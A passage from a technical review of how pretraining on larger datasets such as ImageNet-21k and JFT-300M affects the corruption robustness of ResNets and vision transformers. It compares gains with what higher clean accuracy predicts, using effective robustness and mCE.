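| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% (77.9%) | 65.8% (84.0%) | 67.7% (84.1%) |
| ViT-L/16 | 49.3% (76.5%) | 70.0% (85.1%) | 76.1% (87.1%) |

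Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped all four networks, by 7 to 21 percentage points. Replacing ImageNet-21k with the much larger JFT-300M brought a smaller further gain, but it made ResNet-50x1 worse on both clean and corrupted images. Across the full set of networks, the gains depended on network size.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Gain from ImageNet-21k over ImageNet-1k | Further gain from JFT-300M |
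|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 23 | 6.8 | −1.7 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 13.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 20.7 | 6.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | – | 7.6 |

Among the ResNets, both gains grow with each increase in model size. The gain from JFT-300M varies more, from slightly negative to 8.1 points. Testing only ResNet-50x1 would suggest that going beyond ImageNet-21k doesn't help. Kolesnikov and colleagues had already found, for clean accuracy, that a larger dataset can fail to help a small network, or even harm it, and that a larger network brings little benefit on a small dataset.

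Robustness to corruptions depends on more than the number of weights. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 have about the same number, but ViT-L/16 divides the image into four times as many patches and so does more computation. After pretraining on JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 is 5 points more accurate than ViT-L/32 on corrupted images. It also beats ResNet-152x4, which has three times as many weights.

### Vision transformers without large datasets

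Without extra data, larger vision transformers were no more robust than smaller ones. ViT-L/16 was 2.9 points less accurate than ViT-B/16 on corrupted images when both were trained only on ImageNet-1k. It was 4.2 points more accurate after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and 8.4 points more accurate after pretraining on JFT-300M.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the vision transformer's need for data to its design. Convolutions build in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples.

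"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compares models pretrained on 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M and on the full dataset, with the same training settings each time. On clean images, ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 when both were pretrained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. All the images came from one collection, so differences in image source cannot explain the reversal.

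The training recipe also matters. As in the ARES results, the ViT-L trained only on ImageNet-1k is much less accurate than one trained with a better recipe, so the weak baseline probably accounts for some of the 20.7-point gain from ImageNet-21k.

### Other differences between the released networks

Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtained the weights for these networks from the original developers, who had used different training settings for each dataset.

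| Networks | Dataset | Passes over the dataset | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNets | ImageNet-1k | 90 | 115 million |
| BiT ResNets | ImageNet-21k | 90 | 1.3 billion |
| BiT ResNets | JFT-300M | 40 | 12 billion |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 300 | 384 million |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 90 | 1.3 billion |
| ViT-B | JFT-300M | 7 | 2.1 billion |

A BiT ResNet pretrained on JFT-300M processed about a hundred times as many images as one trained on ImageNet-1k, counting repeats. The vision transformers also differ in regularization, depending on the pretraining dataset. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, was ten times stronger on ImageNet-1k than on ImageNet-21k. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was used on both datasets but not on JFT-300M.

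These differences make it hard to say how much of any single gain comes from the data. The link between gain and network size is better supported, at least for the ResNets. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained every ResNet for the same number of passes over a given dataset, so differences in training length cannot explain why ResNet-152x4 gained from JFT-300M and ResNet-50x1 did not. The shared settings may still have suited the large networks better.

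### Varying images, steps and network size separately

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an experiment that removes most of these differences. Google researchers pretrained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, on 1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 or 13 million images from ImageNet-21k. For each model and amount of data, they used five training lengths, from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps of 1,024 images. They repeated all of this with subsets of JFT. They fine-tuned every network on ImageNet-1k in the same way.

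The published results cover nine of the 25 combinations. Each result is the percentage reduction in error relative to the network trained on the fewest images for the fewest steps, so a 40% reduction would turn an error rate of 50% into 30%. The reductions for ResNet-101x3 on ImageNet-C were as follows.

| Training steps | 1.28 million images | 5.2 million images | 13 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
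| 112,000 | 0 (baseline) | 21.2% | 25.9% |
| 457,000 | 7.2% | 29.5% | 36.1% |
| 1.12 million | 0.2% | 16.0% | 38.7% |

Networks in the same row have the same training length and differ only in how many distinct images they trained on. In the top row, using ten times as many images reduced the error by 25.9%. Training longer on the same 1.28 million images reduced the error by at most 7.2%, and by almost nothing at 1.12 million steps. With 13 million images, each increase in training length reduced the error further.

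BiT-S and BiT-M were trained for the same number of passes over datasets of different sizes. The table's diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the equivalent comparison, since every network on it made about 90 passes over its images. The error fell by 38.7% along the diagonal, and two thirds of that reduction was already present at 112,000 steps. More varied images therefore seem to account for more of the benefit than longer training, although the two work best together.

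It also makes training length an unlikely explanation for most of the gain in Orhan's Instagram comparison. However, the networks in the grid were trained with only random crops and mirror images, and stronger augmentation might make long training on a small dataset more useful.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports results for the same grid on seven other test sets, including newly collected photographs and video frames. It summarizes the reduction from the smallest to the largest combination as 20 to 30%, but the individual reductions range from 14.0% to 38.7%, with the largest on ImageNet-C.

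### The advantage of a larger network

The next table shows how much lower the ImageNet-C error of ResNet-101x3 was than that of ResNet-50 with the same images and steps.

| Training steps | ImageNet-21k, 1.28 million | ImageNet-21k, 5.2 million | ImageNet-21k, 13 million | JFT, 1.28 million | JFT, 5.2 million | JFT, 13 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 8.0% | 18.7% | 22.1% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 18.5% |
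| 457,000 | 11.4% | 19.8% | 30.5% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| 1.12 million | 4.2% | 3.1% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 21.5% | 27.2% |

The larger network was better in every comparison, and its advantage was greatest with 13 million images. This table and the previous one together show that going from the smallest to the largest amount of ImageNet-21k data and training reduced ResNet-50's error by about 21%, compared with 38.7% for ResNet-101x3. The controlled experiment thus supports the pattern in the released networks.

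It does so only up to 13 million images, about 4% of JFT-300M. The only evidence that small ResNets stop gaining somewhere between ImageNet-21k and the full JFT-300M comes from the released networks.

### A weaker baseline than ImageNet-1k

The reductions in the grid overstate what a user would gain by adding ImageNet-21k to ordinary ImageNet-1k training, because the baseline network was pretrained on 1.28 million images spread across the classes of ImageNet-21k. That averages roughly 60 images per class, compared with almost 1,300 in ImageNet-1k, and most of the ImageNet-21k classes are not in the final test.

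The released ResNet-101x3 networks have the same architecture as the network in the grid and were also trained for 90 passes over their pretraining data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k reduced their error on corrupted images from 46.6% to 36.9%, a relative reduction of 21%. The relative reduction in the grid was larger, at 38.7%, most likely because its baseline was weaker.

If training is too short, pretraining on ImageNet-21k can give lower clean accuracy than pretraining on ImageNet-1k. Kolesnikov and colleagues found this when they used the usual amount of training for ImageNet-1k, about 100 million processed images. Training three or ten times longer reversed the result. On JFT-300M, the error of a ResNet-101x3 seemed to stop falling over eight GPU-weeks but had clearly fallen after eight GPU-months. Lowering the learning rate too early also made the final network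 significantly worse. These experiments measured only clean accuracy, but a network that has not trained long enough to benefit on clean images is unlikely to be a fair test of robustness.

### Long training on few images

Too much training can reduce the benefit of extra data. Training ResNet-101x3 on 5.2 million images from ImageNet-21k lowered its ImageNet-C error by 29.5% after 457,000 steps, or about 90 passes through the images, but by only 16.0% after 1.12 million steps, or about 220 passes. The researchers think the likely cause is overfitting, where the network fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones.

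Unlike the larger network's error, ResNet-50's stayed about the same when training on the 5.2 million images was extended from 457,000 to 1.12 million steps, as calculated from the two tables. The larger network's advantage therefore fell from 19.8% to 3.1%. A larger network can make better use of a large dataset, but it also has more capacity to memorize a small one.

Subsets of JFT caused much less harm. The reductions in ImageNet-C error were:

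| Training steps | 1.28 million images | 5.2 million images | 13 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 0 (baseline) | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| 457,000 | 4.1% | 19.8% | 23.0% |
| 1.12 million | 5.3% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The paper's figure caption labels this grid ResNet-50, but the accompanying text implies it is ResNet-101x3. The full reduction was 31% for ResNet-50 and about 42% for ResNet-101x3 if the caption is right, or about 17% and 31% if the text is right. Either way, the main conclusions hold, and neither network became noticeably worse with long training.

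These percentages do not show whether JFT or ImageNet-21k is the better source, because each grid has its own baseline. The researchers do not explain why JFT subsets led to less overfitting. Noisy labels may be harder to memorize, but they did not test this.

The early layers of a network may also become less robust to corruption during training of ordinary length. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a ResNet-18 computed from clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures. In the early layers, the two sets of features were most similar near the start of training and then became less similar, but the deeper layers showed no such decline.

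Yang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 for 90 passes over ImageNet-1k but froze its early layers partway through. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 42.5%, compared with 39.2% for normal training. Resetting the early layers to an earlier state and then updating them only slowly gave 43.1%. Neither method used extra images, and their gains of 3 to 4 points are about half of what ResNet-50x1 gained from ImageNet-21k, although the two baselines differ. Yang and colleagues did not vary the size of the pretraining dataset, so it is unclear whether more data would prevent the drift.

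### Newer networks and larger datasets

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 released networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Its measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified pictures that a network gets wrong after someone alters them. The researchers averaged it over six kinds of alteration, one of which is ImageNet-C, and fitted this formula:

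$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

According to the formula, ten times as many weights lower the ASR by 12.5 percentage points, while ten times as many images lower it by only half a point. A formula that uses only the number of images gives a drop of 3.2 points per tenfold increase, but much of that is because larger networks usually train on more images.

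The half-point figure is a poor guide to what more data would do for a particular network. The formula has no term for the interaction between the number of images and the number of weights, so it predicts the same benefit from extra images for small and large networks. The results for ResNets and vision transformers contradict this. The 36 networks also differ in training method, and some learned from captions or from images alone instead of class labels.

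A comparison of matched networks in the same study is more informative. BEiTv2-B is a vision transformer of the same size as ViT-B/16 that learns first from unlabelled images. One version was then fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k, while the other trained on labelled ImageNet-21k images before fine-tuning. The extra stage lowered the ASR on ImageNet-C from 19.6% to 16.8% averaged over the five severities, and from 36.2% to 31.1% at the highest severity. This improvement is modest beside the 13.6 points of accuracy that ViT-B/16 gained from ImageNet-21k, although the two measures differ. BEiTv2-B's stronger baseline probably explains some of the gap.

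The study also includes CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions. Two of these have the same architecture and were trained on web images selected by the same method. The one trained on 400 million images had an average ASR of 28.9% on ImageNet-C, and the one trained on 2.5 billion had 24.9%. A third, trained on 2 billion quality-filtered images, did better than both, with 22.0%. The choice of images can therefore matter as much as their number, even at this scale.

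Across all 36 networks, larger training sets were associated with only a moderate fall in the ASR on ImageNet-C. The fall was much steeper on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The researchers suggest that large web collections contain many such renditions but few images with the noise and blur of ImageNet-C.

The small networks tested by Bhojanapalli and colleagues fit the explanation that the training data contain too few corrupted pictures. Replacing ImageNet-21k with JFT-300M raised ResNet-50x1's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 26.8% to 35.5% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-C. ViT-B/32 gained 11 points on ImageNet-R and nothing on ImageNet-C. But the largest networks improved substantially on both, so the shortage of corrupted pictures cannot be the whole explanation.

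## Are the gains larger than higher clean accuracy predicts?

The gains are usually larger than higher clean accuracy predicts, but not by much. Pretraining on a large dataset also raises clean accuracy, and networks that do better on clean images normally do better on corrupted ones too. In most of the available comparisons, higher clean accuracy accounts for more than half of the gain on corrupted images. The rest is generally less than 5 percentage points. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1k can differ by about that much in accuracy on corrupted images, even when their clean accuracy is the same.

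### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness in 2020 to separate robustness from accuracy. They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical networks. One is 80% accurate on the standard test and 75% accurate on a shifted test, where the images differ in some way from the standard ones. The other scores 90% and 76%. Its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 for the first network, and its slightly higher score on the shifted images may only reflect its higher accuracy overall.

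To find out what is normal for a given clean accuracy, they used 78 standard networks, trained only on ImageNet-1k and without any technique meant to make them robust. They plotted each network's accuracy on the shifted images against its clean accuracy and fitted a line. The points lie closest to a straight line after a logit transformation of both accuracies:

$$\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

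This is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. The accuracy that the line predicts for a network with clean accuracy $x$ is

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\left(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\right)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of logit. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the predicted accuracy:

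$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\right)$$

A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero. The fit excludes networks trained on extra data, so they cannot raise the baseline they are compared with.

Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted images when a technique is applied to a particular network:

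$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f)$$

Here $f'$ is the network with the technique and $f$ is the same network without it. Comparing ImageNet-C accuracy with and without pretraining measures relative robustness, which shows whether pretraining helps, but not whether it helps more than any other way of raising clean accuracy would. Effective robustness is also insufficient alone, because a technique can move a network above the line by lowering its clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore argue that a useful technique should improve both relative and effective robustness.

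### Predicting mCE from clean error

The same approach works roughly with mCE. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two networks trained without extra data, ResNet-50 (23.9% clean error, mCE 76.7) and ResNeXt-101 (20.7%, 66.7), which can serve as a baseline. On a straight line through these two points, mCE falls by about 3.1 points for each percentage point drop in clean error. The table compares the line's predictions with the results for other networks in the same study.

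| Network | Clean error | Predicted mCE | Actual mCE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 17.8% | 57.6 | 51.7 | −5.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | 22.4% | 72.0 | 65.8 | −6.2 |
| ResNet-50 with SE layers | 22.4% | 72.0 | 68.2 | −3.8 |
| ResNet-50 with CBAM layers | 22.4% | 72.0 | 70.0 | −2.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 69.8 | 69.3 | −0.5 |

Instagram pretraining lowered the mCE of ResNeXt-101 by 15 points. The line predicts about 9 of these points from the lower clean error, which leaves about 6 unexplained. ImageNet-21k pretraining lowered the mCE of ResNet-50 by 11 points, of which the line predicts fewer than 5.

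A line through two data points is only a rough guide, and an excess of 6 points is not unusual enough to be conclusive. Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) layers, which adjust the strength of each feature channel using a summary of the whole image, put ResNet-50 almost 4 points below the line without any extra images. Retraining can also shift the scores. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 with different code, they got mCEs of 80.6 and 74.0 instead of 76.7 and 69.3.

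The excess is also unevenly spread over the corruption types. Drawing a separate line for each group of corruptions gives these results, in points of corruption error below the prediction:

| Group | ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | ResNeXt-101, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 13.2 | 8.2 |
| Blur | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Weather | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| Digital | 9.5 | 6.3 |

Both pretrained networks do better on noise and digital corruptions than their clean accuracy predicts, and the Instagram network also does better than predicted on weather. On blur, both do about as well as predicted.

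Relative mCE subtracts clean error, but it can still fall as a side effect of higher clean accuracy, because more accurate networks normally lose less accuracy when images are corrupted. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, and ResNeXt-101 has 91.1. A line through these two values predicts 78.5 at the Instagram network's clean error, and the actual value is 65.6. Higher clean accuracy therefore predicts about half of the Instagram network's 25.5-point improvement over ResNeXt-101.

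### Corruption results for 204 networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, 30 of them trained on much more data than ImageNet-1k, and list the average accuracy on corrupted images for most of them. The average covers 38 corruptions but only 20 kinds, because 18 kinds count twice, once applied in memory and once read from the compressed image files of ImageNet-C. The averages are therefore not directly comparable with an mCE.

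They report an effective robustness on corruptions of between 13 and 14 points for three networks trained with augmentation or on corrupted images. Combined with the accuracies of those networks, these values imply approximately this line:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = 1.41\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 1.85$$

For example, at 82.7% clean accuracy, the logit is 1.56, the right-hand side is 0.35, and the predicted accuracy on corrupted images is 58.8%. The slope is above 1, so doubling the odds of being right on a clean image multiplies the odds on a corrupted image by about 2.7. This is why relative mCE tends to improve with clean accuracy. A typical network with 76% clean accuracy loses about 32 points on corrupted images, while one with 85% loses about 21.

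The table applies the line to several networks with and without extra data.

| Network | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 41.6% | 44.6% | −3.1 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50x1 | ImageNet-21k | 80.4% | 52.2% | 53.5% | −1.3 |
| ResNet-101 | None | 77.4% | 46.1% | 47.1% | −1.0 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2% | 53.5% | 50.9% | 2.6 |
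| ResNet-152 | None | 78.3% | 47.8% | 49.0% | −1.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | 44.7% | 2.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | None | 79.3% | 49.7% | 51.1% | −1.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram | 82.7% | 60.8% | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Instagram | 85.4% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.0 |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | ImageNet-21k | 85.2% | 67.3% | 64.9% | 2.3 |
| PNASNet-5 | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 58.9% | 2.9 |

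All the networks with extra data are within 3 points of the line. The smallest Instagram network is no more accurate on corrupted images than PNASNet-5, which has the same clean accuracy and was trained only on ImageNet-1k. Standard networks with similar clean accuracy also vary considerably on corrupted images. Inception-ResNet-v2 and SE-ResNeXt-101 both have a clean accuracy of about 80.3%, but score 56.9% and 52.3% on corrupted images.

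Pretraining looks somewhat better when the comparison stays within one architecture. The ordinary ResNets and ResNeXt-101 are below the line, and the versions with extra data are 2 to 4 points higher relative to it. In the matched ResNeXt-101 pair, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 11.1 points, of which the line predicts 7.7, leaving 3.5. For ResNet-50, the line predicts almost 9 of the 10.6 points gained, although BiT also changed the normalization and training recipe.

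The two ResNet-152 networks show why relative robustness also matters. The one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has higher effective robustness but is slightly less accurate on corrupted images. It is above the line only because its clean accuracy is 2 points lower, so a user would gain nothing by choosing it.

### BiT ResNets and vision transformers

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested enough networks for a closer comparison, and in one case pretraining on more data gave almost no robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts. A ResNet-50x1 pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an accuracy of 80.1% on clean images and 53.0% on corrupted ones. Two larger ResNets trained only on ImageNet-1k have similar scores. ResNet-50x3 scores 80.0% and 51.1%, and ResNet-101x3 scores 80.3% and 53.4%. The extra data allowed a network with 23 million weights to match ones with 207 and 401 million.

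A line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on corrupted images, both on a logit scale, was fitted to the five ResNets trained only on ImageNet-1k (slope 1.25, intercept −1.62). It serves as a baseline for comparing all the networks, including vision transformers. The table shows how many percentage points each network's accuracy on corrupted images is above that line.

| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
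|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50x3 | −1.6 | −1.4 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| ViT-L/32 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 7.6 | 7.6 |

ImageNet-21k pretraining raised the ResNets' accuracy on corrupted images by 7 to 11 points, but changed their effective robustness by between −0.8 and 1.5 points. Higher clean accuracy therefore explains nearly all of the gain.

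The vision transformers are well above the ResNet line, but they have most of that advantage without extra data. ImageNet-21k pretraining raised the accuracy of ViT-L/16 on corrupted images by 20.7 points, but only 3.5 of those points were a gain in effective robustness. ViT-B/32 gained no effective robustness. Weak baselines therefore explain most of the transformers' large raw gains.

Architecture matters more here than the pretraining dataset. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50x3 have nearly the same clean accuracy (84.0% and 84.1%), yet ViT-B/16 is 6 points more accurate on corrupted images. A reader comparing a pretrained transformer with an ordinary ResNet could easily attribute this difference to the data.

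JFT-300M adds a little more than ImageNet-21k does. Effective robustness is higher with JFT-300M for all five ResNets, by up to 2.6 points. Among the transformers it rises by 1.1 to 1.5 points for three, barely changes for ViT-H/14, and falls by 1.3 for ViT-L/32. Some pairs show the benefit without any line:

- ResNet-101x1 has lower clean accuracy with JFT-300M than with ImageNet-21k (81.6% versus 82.4%) but higher accuracy on corrupted images (59.0% versus 58.1%).
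- ViT-B/16 has almost the same clean accuracy with either dataset (84.1% and 84.0%), but JFT-300M gives it 1.9 points more on corrupted images.

These numbers depend on extending the line well beyond the data it is based on. The five ResNets used for the line have clean accuracies between 76.8% and 80.4%, while the pretrained networks reach 88.3%. With the steeper slope implied by Taori and colleagues' results, the largest ResNet's excess after JFT-300M pretraining falls from 4.8 to 2.7 points. A small excess at high clean accuracy could therefore come from a slightly wrong slope.

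### Why researchers have drawn different conclusions

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves robustness "far beyond" what its effect on clean accuracy predicts, and they say the same of larger models, self-attention and data augmentation. Their results strongly support this for augmentation, since ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix is 24 mCE points below the two-point line. The gain from pretraining exceeds the prediction by about 6 points, which is much harder to describe as "far beyond".

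The claim about larger models depends on the baseline used for expected robustness. A line from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101 already includes the improvement from a larger network in the expected gain, and ResNet-152 falls almost exactly on that line. Someone who compared networks of equal size would expect a smaller gain from higher clean accuracy and would attribute more of the gain to pretraining.

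*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* seems to suggest otherwise. The paper tested 39 networks from 12 groups, such as BiT and EfficientNet, on 23 robustness measures. It trained a simple classifier to guess a network's group from its ImageNet accuracy, then checked how much adding a robustness measure improved the guesses. Most measures helped little. The most informative ones came from separately collected photographs and videos, while those made from ImageNet pictures, such as ImageNet-C, added less.

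Pretraining could still change effective robustness, because a measure can be poor at separating 12 groups even if one or two do better than expected. The researchers point out that the result also depends on which networks were included.

The same study contains some evidence of robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts. The researchers used ImageNet accuracy to predict each robustness measure and found one statistically significant pattern in the prediction errors that was shared across the measures. Some networks were therefore consistently more or less robust than their clean accuracy suggested. The researchers also conclude that larger networks and datasets improve robustness disproportionately, while improving accuracy on the ImageNet validation set only marginally. However, they did not fit a trend line to standard networks, so the large reductions in ImageNet-C error that they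 report do not measure effective robustness.

Taori and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion, mainly about natural distribution shifts. Of the approaches they tested, only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved effective robustness on several of these shifts, and the improvements were uneven. They report the following results for ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original.

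| Network and extra data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| Four ResNeXt-101 networks, Instagram | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| ResNet-101, JFT-300M | −0.23 |
| Five BiT-M networks, ImageNet-21k | −1.4 to −0.3 |

The ResNet-101 pretrained on 300 million images is thus slightly worse on ImageNetV2 than its clean accuracy predicts, but 2.6 points better than predicted on corrupted images. Such mismatches are common among the networks with extra data or a robustness technique. The correlation between their effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so results for natural shifts are weak evidence about corruptions.

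### More images from the same source

Taori and colleagues also tested whether the number of images alone affects effective robustness. They trained networks on a half, a quarter, and so on down to one thirty-second of the images in each ImageNet-1k class. In another experiment, they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested every network on the 125 classes that all the training sets shared. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both the clean images and ImageNetV2, but the networks stayed on the trend line, so their effective robustness did not change.

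Some networks trained on Instagram images did better, and Taori and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the difference. One is that the subsets all came from ImageNet-1k, so a larger one contained more pictures of the same kind, whereas a new collection may add different kinds of pictures or labels. The other is that extra data may improve effective robustness only once a network is close to the highest clean accuracy it can reach, which would require more than 1.28 million images. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

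They also used ImageNetV2, not corrupted images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained networks on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and tested them on one corruption, simulated fog. Accuracy on foggy images again rose with clean accuracy along the same line. Longer training and different settings also moved networks along the line, not above it.

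These results suggest that pretraining improves effective robustness only if it adds something new, not just more examples. However, neither study varied the diversity of a large pretraining dataset while keeping its size fixed.

### Where the trend line is unreliable

Effective robustness is only meaningful if clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy well among standard networks. Miller and colleagues checked this for more than 3,000 networks and several kinds of shift. They measured how closely the two accuracies followed a line using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. On CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for brightness. Many other corruptions also followed a line, but several did not, and Gaussian noise was the clearest exception.

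Networks with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ widely under noise for reasons unrelated to extra data. This matters because ImageNet-21k pretraining exceeded the prediction for ResNet-50 most on noise, by 13.2 points of corruption error. Averaging over all corruption types hides the problem because it mixes types that follow the line with types that do not. Miller and colleagues studied corruptions on CIFAR-10, so the fit may be better or worse on ImageNet-C, but the wide differences between standard ImageNet networks suggest a similar problem.

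They also found no general rule for pretrained networks. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 followed the same line as networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. On photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, the pretrained networks followed a clearly different line.

Networks with higher accuracy on familiar data can even be less accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data can cause this when combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the class. They proved a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier under such conditions. Instagram hashtags and the labels of JFT-300M are noisy, so these conditions could arise in pretraining. However, among the networks compared here, those with higher clean accuracy are generally better on corrupted images too.

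Effective robustness also depends on which images are used to measure clean accuracy. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP networks trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC networks generally had higher effective robustness when clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks had higher effective robustness when it was measured on held-out YFCC images.

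The reversal occurs because a network tends to score lower on a standard test that does not match its training data. The trend line then predicts lower accuracy on the shifted test too, so the network's actual accuracy there looks better than expected.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each training dataset:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\left(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

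Here $x$ and $y$ are the accuracies on the two tests, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ are fitted to the networks. Using both accuracies in the prediction can remove most of an apparent advantage. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, networks trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when the prediction used only CIFAR-10 accuracy. Adding ImageNet accuracy reduced this to 0.6 points.

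The problem is probably smaller for networks that are pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, because the ImageNet test matches the last stage of their training. It may not disappear, since fine-tuning can itself change effective robustness and much of what they learned still comes from other images. An excess of 2 to 4 points on corrupted images is about the size of the advantage that disappeared in the CIFAR-10.2 comparison. Shi and colleagues tested natural shifts, not corruptions, so it is unknown whether a second test would have the same effect here. Researchers could try it for ImageNet-21k, but outsiders have no labelled test images from JFT-300M or the Instagram collection.

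## Could augmentation or corrupted training images explain the gains?

The training recipe explains part of the gains, and in one comparison it contributes almost as much as the extra images. Pretrained networks may also have an advantage because their training images include blurred, noisy or compressed photographs, though the available studies test this only indirectly. Such exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pretrained networks also do well on distortions that rarely occur in photographs.

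### AugReg and ImageNet-21k

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) studied how far augmentation and regularization (together called "AugReg") can replace extra data for vision transformers. For augmentation, they used Mixup and RandAugment, which applies a few randomly chosen operations to each image, such as rotation or a brightness change. For regularization, they used dropout and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training.

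Hwang and colleagues list the accuracy of five ViT-B/16 networks before their own fine-tuning experiments. All five had already been trained on ImageNet-1k, and two are CLIP networks.

| Pretraining data and recipe | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k with AugReg | 79.2% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-21k without AugReg | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet-21k with AugReg | 84.5% | 66.5% |
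| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 85.3% | 62.6% |
| LAION-2B, about 2 billion captioned images | 85.5% | 63.0% |

When both networks used AugReg, pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised accuracy on corrupted images by 10.5 percentage points. When both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, AugReg raised it by 8.2 points. These gains can't be meaningfully added, because the list has no ImageNet-1k network without AugReg, and AugReg may help more on a small dataset than on a large one. The ImageNet-21k network without AugReg was only 2.3 points more accurate than the ImageNet-1k network with it, but that difference understates the benefit of the extra data because only the ImageNet-1k network used AugReg.

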